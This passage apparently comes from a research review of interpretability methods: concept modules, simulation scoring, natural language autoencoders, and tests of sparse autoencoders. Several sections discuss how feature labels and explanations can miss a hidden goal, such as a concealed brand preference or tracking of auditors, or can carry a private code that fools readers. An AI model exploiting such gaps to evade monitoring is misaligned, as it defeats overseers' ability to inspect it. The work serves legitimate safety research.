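Guide Labs penalized linear correlation between the sum over known concepts and the sum over unknown ones, to keep the two separate. The correlation stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply while concept contribution was also climbing. Guide Labs attributes the rise in correlation to a training schedule that hid too much of the text and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Instruction tuning raised concept contribution to 0.893, its highest value, and nearly doubled the correlation.

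If the known and unknown concepts carry the same information, how much of it counts as labeled is partly arbitrary. Suppressing a known concept may also leave a copy of it among the unknown ones. The penalty on overlap covers only linear correlation, so the two groups could share information in other ways even when the measured overlap is low.

Editing concepts did not reliably steer a checkpoint from late in pretraining, even though its concept contribution was about 0.85. The release announcement says that high concept contribution matters because it means that editing the concepts changes what the model does. The researchers added the direction for each of 72 random concepts to the model's activations at several layers while it wrote. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering averaged 1.07 for the concept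 and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for putting the concept's label and description in the prompt. About a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered toward them.

Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such interventions in training. After a short period of training with steering during mid-training, the averages rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score was then 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 from prompting the earlier checkpoint.

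The split of the logits is still exact despite the failure. Changing a concept's strength inside the module, with the other terms held fixed, changes the logits by exactly the amount the formula predicts. The steering test intervened in earlier layers, and concept contribution does not measure how those layers respond.

### The layers before the concept module

Concept contribution covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers before the module do most of the computation, and the score does not depend on whether anyone understands them. Guide Labs can estimate which words in a prompt influenced an output, but this does not explain the steps in between. The company describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

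Suppose a model has learned to favor one company's laptops. When a user asks for advice, it recommends that company, and the module shows strong contributions from "consumer electronics" and "product comparison". Both labels are correct, and the remainder could be zero, but the concepts describe only the topic of the answer. Earlier layers computed the preference for the company. Attribution graphs are meant to trace a decision back through the layers, although they assign more of it to error nodes.

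## Testing whether the labels account for what the features explain

Guide Labs checked its labels by having a language model rate how well they fit. A stricter test is to discard the features' strengths and measure how much of them can be rebuilt from the labels. In the toy model, a reader who knows a feature is labeled "French text" can look at a French question and predict that the feature is strong. With the label "questions about food", the reader would often predict the wrong strength.

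### Simulation scoring

Most work of this kind builds on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity on each token and wrote a short explanation. A language model then predicted the neuron's activity on each token of a text, given only the explanation and the text. This method is called simulation scoring, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

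OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of one GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested explanations from this set. It checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others, and whether it had the causal role that the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such causal role.

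A good simulation score is also easier to get than a good reconstruction. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large score as well as correct ones, although they would severely disrupt the model if inserted into it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that overly broad labels, such as "stop" in the example from Gao and colleagues, can score well too. OpenAI warned that a high-scoring explanation may describe only a correlation, which could fail on unfamiliar text. For example, if nearly all formal questions came from auditors, "formal tone" would score very well for a feature that tracks auditors.

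### Running a model on its labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put the predictions back into the model. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from texts on which it was active.
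3. Llama 3 8B, another language model, read a new text and one label, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. It did this for every feature.
4. The researchers rescaled the ratings, kept the 32 largest, combined those features' directions, and used the result as the layer's output.

For 10,000 texts, this took 327 million ratings. The researchers rescaled the ratings because Llama predicted strong activity far too often. For each feature, they matched the distribution of the ratings to that of the feature's real strengths. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its ratings stay above zero.

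The intact model's loss on these texts was 3.19 nats. The transcoder with its real strengths raised the loss to about that of an early version of Pythia, trained on 25% of the data. With strengths predicted from labels, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15%. That loss was statistically similar to the loss with the MLP's output set to zero, so the labels recovered roughly 0% by the loss-recovered formula. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the strengths of randomly chosen features, instead of those with the best labels, the model did worse than with zeros.

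The main problem was false alarms. When a feature should have been inactive, Llama correctly predicted that it would be about 80% of the time. On any given token, 32,736 of the 32,768 features should be inactive, so a 20% error rate means about 6,500 false alarms alongside 32 active features. Even a 1% error rate would produce over 300 false alarms. Rescaling removes most of them, but it also removes many correct predictions.

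The result of roughly 0% is probably too low, because it depends on how well the rescaling works, and 10,000 ratings are few for features that are so rarely active. When the researchers matched the ratings to the real strengths on the test texts, the labels did better than zeros, and the researchers expect the same from a larger sample of ratings. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also make better predictions from the same labels. However, the test made the task easier by taking the features' directions from the transcoder, so the labels had to predict only when a feature is active, not what it does to the output.

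### Replacing the dictionary with text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that does without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces an activation. Training minimizes the average of

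‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R is the reconstructor. All activations are first scaled to length 1. The FVE has the same definition as for an SAE.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read several hundred thousand snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this training, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

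Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor could closely approximate h. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions, and a penalty kept the verbalizer's style close to its starting point. For three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective does not require the words to be true, or even readable, so the FVE may not be the number the strict test should produce, even though only words pass from one model to the other. In early experiments without the initial training on Claude's guesses, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

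The researchers checked for a hidden code by editing finished descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting them to remove contradictions. The researchers expected this, since both changes remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that some false claims were improving the reconstruction.

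### Steering with an edited description

The same group also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times. This suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

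In a second example, the system prompt implied that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common and worked better than steering with a random vector. This is stronger evidence because the edit did not mention the answer it produced.

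Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the model's choice but doubt that the experiment shows this state is a belief about rewards. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt that mentions a penalty. This objection seems right. The steering experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that the model responds to sensibly. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original description was correct, because steering strongly enough toward "mouse" could change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned "rabbit".

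### How many of the claims are false

Many claims in the descriptions are about the text the model has just read, so they can be checked even though the model's thinking can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check these claims for the Opus 4.6 system. The text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description referred to a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

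The researchers advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur on neighboring tokens, since these are more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time and ran the reconstructor again. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

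Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found still higher rates in four systems that Anthropic had released for open models, where the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These rates do not measure errors about the model's computation. If a model is planning to write "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit is true of the model but counts as unsupported by the text.

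The descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, given only the description, could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek's group also trained three systems of their own and found that an index combining false or unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.96. This is less favorable than the flat rate Anthropic found, though the models and judges were different.

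A description can be informative but false because the reconstructor only needs to tell activations apart. Suppose a verbalizer for the toy model wrote "English" for every French question and "French" for every English one. A reconstructor trained with it would learn that "English" means a first number of 12. The FVE would be as high as with true descriptions, even though every description named the wrong language. Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds early evidence of this difference in work by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions at determining what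 those activations represented.

### Starting from deliberately false descriptions

In July 2026, two researchers tested how well activations can be reconstructed from false statements, in an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite. They used Anthropic's code to train two systems on activations from Qwen2.5-7B. For the normal system, Claude guessed what the model was processing, as in the original method. For the other, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. For example, one snippet advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that this art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

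They then ran the same reinforcement learning on both systems and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text.

| System | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

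The system that started from falsehoods almost matched the normal system's FVE, even though over 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made it slightly more truthful but made the normal system less truthful.

Training did remove words that didn't help the reconstructor. In another version, the researchers had added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's guesses. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, probably because descriptions have a limited length and a sentence that never varies cannot help distinguish one activation from another. A false claim can help if it varies with the text, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

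The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true details are enough. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when it was supposed to write only falsehoods. The last paragraph of a description, which concerns the final token, also affects the reconstruction far more than the others do, and a system trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims depend on the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns to decode them, as in the toy example with the languages reversed.

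The first explanation has better support in Qwen2.5-7B, because the last paragraph alone gives almost the whole score. It also makes the 0.7% somewhat less alarming, since the judge may have given little credit to a correct quotation inside a false sentence. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found something similar in one of Anthropic's released systems for the same model. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

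Dingeto also found evidence for the second explanation, but in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, trained without the first pair's outputs, mostly could not use this wording but could still use the true claims. An independent reconstructor is therefore a good way to detect a code. In the toy example, a reader who took "English" literally would reconstruct the wrong activation.

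The July experiment used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. Even its normal system described the text much less accurately than the Opus 4.6 system. The Opus 4.6 system had a lower FVE, 0.61, so the more accurate descriptions gave the worse reconstruction, though comparisons between different models and judges are rough. A claim that is false about the text could in principle describe something real in the computation. The result shows that an FVE near 0.7 is possible when almost every claim is false, but not that every such system makes many false claims.

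Later work suggests that training needs to reward truth separately from reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), the latter a co-author of the original Anthropic paper, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate and lost little on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making descriptions less useful. For example, descriptions at first got better at revealing how the model solved math problems and when a book was written, but then got worse at both. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction reward to account for all the activations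 that fit a description, not only their average. In their three models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% with the usual reward to 61–73%.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

With an ordinary dictionary, one can calculate a labeled share more directly by reconstructing the activation from only the interpreted features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for GPT-2 Small on the task Wang and colleagues studied, in which the model must name the person who receives something.

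Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 activations at the end of 2,000 such sentences. Some features responded to particular names. For example, one was strongly active when "Mary" was the right answer, but not when Mary was the giver. The full SAE explained 99.7% of the activations' variance, but the fifteen features most selective for names explained only 30.7%. The other features may represent the place, the object or the sentence structure, but nobody had labeled them.

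The fifteen features affect the answer, but the model is almost as accurate without them. Removing a single feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on sentences where that feature's name was the answer, and made almost no difference on other sentences. When Munigety removed all fifteen, the average lead fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and accuracy fell from 100% to 98.4%. The fifteen features account for 31% of the variance, but about 10% of the lead and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

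The last two figures underestimate how much the model uses information about names, because other features can carry the same information and attention heads in later layers can supply it again, as the backup heads in Wang's circuit did. But the gap still shows that a monitor watching these fifteen features could miss much of what leads to the answer. A label that correctly predicts when a feature is active can also be a poor guide to how much the feature matters. Among ten features, those that distinguished most sharply between the two roles of a name, and so had the clearest labels, tended to have smaller effects on the output, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features were still active at the right times, but removing one had only about half its usual effect.

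This study, by one independent researcher, covers one task in a model with 124 million parameters. The 99.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because the SAE was trained only on sentences built from a few templates with 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and it used about 87 features at a time. An SAE trained on general text would probably explain less of the variance, and the share belonging to any fifteen features could be higher or lower.

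### Which of these numbers are labeled shares

Two of these results are labeled shares, and a third only looks like one.

| Result | What it measures | Labeled share? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more for about 1,000 GPT-2 neurons | Correlation between predicted and real activity | No, it rates one label at a time |
| About 0% in Paulo and Belrose's test | Loss recovered with strengths predicted from labels | Yes, and wrong labels lower it |
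| FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude models | Variance rebuilt from text | Only in form, because the text can be false |
| 99.7% for the GPT-2 SAE | Variance explained by all features | No |
| 30.7% for fifteen name features | Variance explained by interpreted features | Yes, but wrong labels would not lower it |

Paulo and Belrose's figure comes closest to what a reader of labels would want to know, although it is from one layer of a small model and would probably rise with better predictions. To get a comparable figure for a natural language autoencoder, researchers would have to delete the false claims from each description before computing the FVE, and use a reconstructor that had not been trained together with the verbalizer. Checking the descriptions against the text would still not show whether claims about the model's own plans are true.

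## High scores with missing or mistaken features

Good labels can't make up for a dictionary that lacks a feature the model uses, or that has merged two features into one. Nobody has the correct list of features for a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations that they build from a list of features they chose themselves.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) treated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on the activations, each with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. Nobody could know these ideal settings for a real model. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine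 similarity above 0.8 with it.

In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It allows only a fixed number of active features on each input, and Korznikov's group think this strict limit allows fewer wrong solutions. The other three could score 67% because, with 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, some combination of wrong directions usually comes fairly close to the activation.

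The second version was more realistic. The most common features were active on 6% of activations and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

In both versions, each feature was active independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with 16,384 features, some of which tend to occur together or only when a broader feature is active. Korznikov's group ran the same four designs on it, and TopK again did best. A TopK SAE with 20 active features explained 90% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained 89%, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for the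 TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

Explained variance was still somewhat useful for comparing designs. Among SAEs with the same number of active features, those that explained more variance mostly matched the true features better. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that another design, Matching Pursuit, was an exception. It improved its reconstructions by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

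### Why rare features go missing

SAE training minimizes the squared error averaged over all activations. Leaving out a feature that has strength s and is active on a fraction p of tokens adds about p × s² to that average. At strength 3, leaving out a feature active on one token in 10 adds about 0.9, while leaving out a feature active on one token in a million adds about 0.000009. The rare feature would have to be about 316 times as strong as the common one for its omission to add as much error.

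The same arithmetic explains how an SAE could score 71% with so few of the true features. The frequencies in the second test were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of the features were active less than once in 1,000 activations. Together, these rare features contributed about 1.6% of the variance, while the most common 9% of features contributed nearly 60%. An SAE could miss all of the rare features and still explain over 98% of the variance if it reconstructed the rest perfectly.

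In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found the same bias in SAEs for a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They took lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, each with 100 to 200 names. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that mentioned it and picked the five most active features. A language model described these features, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

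Elements that people write about often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. As a rough rule, an SAE with N working features had an even chance of containing a concept that appeared once in N tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, that would take about a billion working features. The largest SAE had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were ever active. Coverage was incomplete even for fairly ordinary knowledge, such as the London boroughs. The model could list them all, but the researchers found features for only about 60%.

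A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone reading the labels would have to think of that combination, which is much harder for a concept they don't know to look for.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about the bias toward common features. They assume that a true list of features exists and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of it, starting with the most common features. In their theorem, an SAE with m features recovers a true feature if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Suppose the second most common feature is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and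 so on. The theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to √m, so an SAE 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many. SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

The same researchers measured coverage in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used lists of prefixes, places and species, each arranged from broad categories to narrow ones. At every level, average coverage was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

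Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs got larger and later returned. In the smallest SAE for one of the models, one feature for the prefix "a" covered 96% of the cases with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, "ab" had its own feature and the broad one covered only 24% of those cases. Much larger SAEs again had a feature that matched "a" well. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features caused it.

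These results are good evidence that larger SAEs find more of the concepts on known lists, at least for embedding models. They can't show how many unknown concepts are still missing, and a goal that mattered only in rare situations would probably be among the last things an SAE learned.

### Features that cancel

SAEs can miss features for reasons other than rarity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless any two of them are hardly ever active at once.

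In one example, a model stores three features in two numbers. The first number holds feature 1, and the second holds feature 2 minus feature 3. If the features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE gives the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 3 is missing and feature 1 looks strongest, although feature 2 actually is. These strengths still reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the error on this input is zero.

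The proof covers only a simplified SAE, with no constants or sparsity penalty, and particular arrangements of overlapping directions. It is also debatable how much the failure in this example matters, because the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation. Later layers that read the activation, like the SAE, receive the same input in both cases. The SAE misidentifies how the activation arose, but it loses no information that those layers could use.

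### Random features in real models

To test SAEs on real models, Korznikov's group compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The researchers trained three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
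- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights largely fix when each feature is active, and only the thresholds and the directions learn.

If the usual scores detected real features, ordinary SAEs should win easily. In the paper's main comparison, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, they did not:

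- For explained variance, the ordinary SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.79.
- For interpretability, meaning how well a label predicts whether its feature is active on a text, the scores were 0.90 and 0.87.
- For probing, which here means identifying something like a text's language or topic from one feature, they were 0.72 and 0.69.
- For causal editing, which means changing one fact (such as the country Paris is in) without disturbing others, they were 0.72 and 0.73.

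The baseline scores in this list don't all come from the same baseline. The table shows the results separately for BatchTopK SAEs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
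| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across three layers in two models, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than these baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of causal editing and probing with one feature.

The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned much about the true features. Its encoder can also learn freely. Korznikov's group calculate that the SAE's directions have practically no chance of matching a given true feature, but they count only similarities of 0.8 or more as a match.

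Another reason the causal editing scores are hard to interpret is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The test averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. Close scores on this test are therefore poor evidence that two SAEs are equally good. This result supports the criticism of the test but not the claim that the baselines match real SAEs.

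The baselines show that a good score on these tests doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's features, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov's group say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same baselines and report the score gap between those baselines and their design on each test.

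Other experiments support the criticism of interpretability scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for a version of GPT-2 with random weights, although SAEs trained from different random starting points did not find the same features in it. A label can therefore correctly describe a pattern in the text even when the model has learned nothing about it.

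Some of the tests are also too noisy to detect small differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeatedly scored one SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In probing with one feature, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. For interpretability scores, the threshold was 0.016. A newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of 5 could reliably detect a difference of 0.004. If frozen baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on that test, the case against the scores would be stronger.

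### Evidence that the features are not arbitrary

Separately trained SAEs should not agree on arbitrary features. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,096 features to five larger ones. They counted a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, which random directions would almost never reach. About 70% of the features had a match in all five. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions with the most variance, the share was usually zero and never above 15%.

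The agreement was greater for common features, as the theory predicts. It also depends on enough training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* studied SAEs trained with little computing power and found that reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between separately trained SAEs was still within 1.5% of the similarity expected from random dictionaries.

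Agreement doesn't prove a feature is correct, because several SAEs could contain the same error. In an SAE with 4,096 features, one feature was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the SAE with 131,072 features had a separate feature for each. Peng and colleagues expect such mixtures to separate as SAEs grow, but they used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true ones, and some of those may also be mixtures.

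### Merged and duplicated concepts

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that people can use features as units of explanation only if each concept has exactly one feature and each feature stands for exactly one concept. The paper derives five requirements: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, no features that mix concepts, no features that are never active, and only a few features active on any input.

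Researchers tested over 600 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), focusing on the features that account for the largest share of the total feature strength on an average input. To check whether a feature mixed several concepts, they gave a language model the feature's label and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly the feature was active. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share, and 64.1% for the rest. This small difference persisted when the researchers changed the models that wrote and judged the labels. The features with the largest share also had 1.64 times as many near-identical partners as the average feature.

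Duplicates can be hard to spot from their labels. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. But their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activation changed the output in almost the same way. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. If an SAE splits a concept among several features this way, each one may look unimportant, and their labels may all leave out what the features have in common.

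One of the five requirements, that no concepts are missing, is difficult to test. Zhang and Wang test it with reconstruction scores, but in Korznikov's artificial data a sparse autoencoder could explain 71% of the variance while missing over 90% of the features.

### Adding up the effects of features

Even if a dictionary had the right features, the sum of their separate effects might not equal their combined effect. Suppose either of two features raises a logit by 1, and both together also raise it by only 1. A formula that adds a fixed effect for each feature will be wrong for some combinations. If all four combinations of present and absent features are equally common, the best such formula leaves a third of the variance in the logit unexplained.

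In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this share in real models. For each prompt, they removed different combinations of the 16 strongest features. They fitted an additive formula to some of the results and tested it on the others. The share it missed was often small, and in all 18 pairings of a model with a behavior it was smaller for the SAE's features than for random rotations of the same directions. For example, when Mistral-7B had to make a verb agree with its subject, the formula typically missed 2% of the variation with the SAE's features and 12% with the rotated ones. This is further evidence that the learned features are not arbitrary.

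An SAE's reconstruction error hardly predicted how well the additive formula worked. The researchers compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B, on three behaviors. They counted how often the formula incorrectly predicted whether removing a combination would raise or lower the model's response. The correlation between this error rate and the reconstruction error ranged from −0.11 to −0.01. For mistakes in choosing the combination with the largest response, the correlation was at most 0.03.

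This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers left the remainder in place throughout, so a poor reconstruction couldn't directly disturb the test. But it means that high explained variance doesn't guarantee that adding up separate effects will give the combined effect.

The problem was worse when the researchers steered a model with several features at once. They tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 exam questions. The best additive formula's ranking of the combinations had a correlation of only 0.59 with the actual ranking. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.78.

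### Uses that don't require a complete list

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary may be useful without being the only correct list of features. Korznikov and colleagues consider one version of this defense, that features may be meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. They answer that researchers usually label and steer features one at a time, and that frozen baselines also did fairly well at probing with five features. But the table gives the defense some support, since the ordinary SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five.

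The defense is more convincing for uses where people can check the result without relying on the dictionary. Someone who wants to detect French text can test a feature on French and English examples, even if the SAE has missed many other concepts. Similarly, people can check steering by reading what the model writes. A feature can also suggest an unexpected explanation of a model's behavior, which researchers can test by changing the model's activations or prompts.

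The defense does not justify conclusions drawn from the absence of a label. The model may represent whether an auditor is present even if no label mentions auditors. The defense also does not justify adding up the contributions of features with harmless labels and treating the total as the share of an answer known to be harmless.

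## How much unexplained computation an unrecognized goal would need

If a model's features left little enough of its computation unexplained, the unexplained part could not contain a goal. How little is enough depends on how often the goal changes the model's output, by how much, and whether the test texts trigger those changes.

### What an average can exclude

Suppose researchers splice a dictionary into a model and measure the KL divergence between the original and the spliced predictions at every token. Call the average D. KL divergence is never negative, so a large value on one token can't offset a value on another. If a fraction f of the tokens have a divergence of at least k nats, those tokens alone contribute at least f × k to the average. Therefore

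f ≤ D / k.

This is Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory.

If the original model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 10 nats means the spliced model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Much smaller divergences can matter too. In the toy model, losing the third number lowers the probability of the right answer from 98% to 50%, a divergence of only 0.6 nats. The table gives the largest share of tokens that could change by each amount.

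| Average KL divergence D | Tokens that can differ by 10 nats | Tokens that can differ by 0.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 60 million |

These are worst cases. A D of 0.1 could also come from a harmless difference of 0.1 nats on every token, so a high D is not evidence of a goal.

A difference in loss gives no such limit, because increases and decreases can cancel. Removing a goal may well lower the loss on some tokens, if the goal had made the correct token less likely. The exception is text sampled from the original model's predictions, where the expected increase in loss equals the KL divergence.

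### Which goals this rules out

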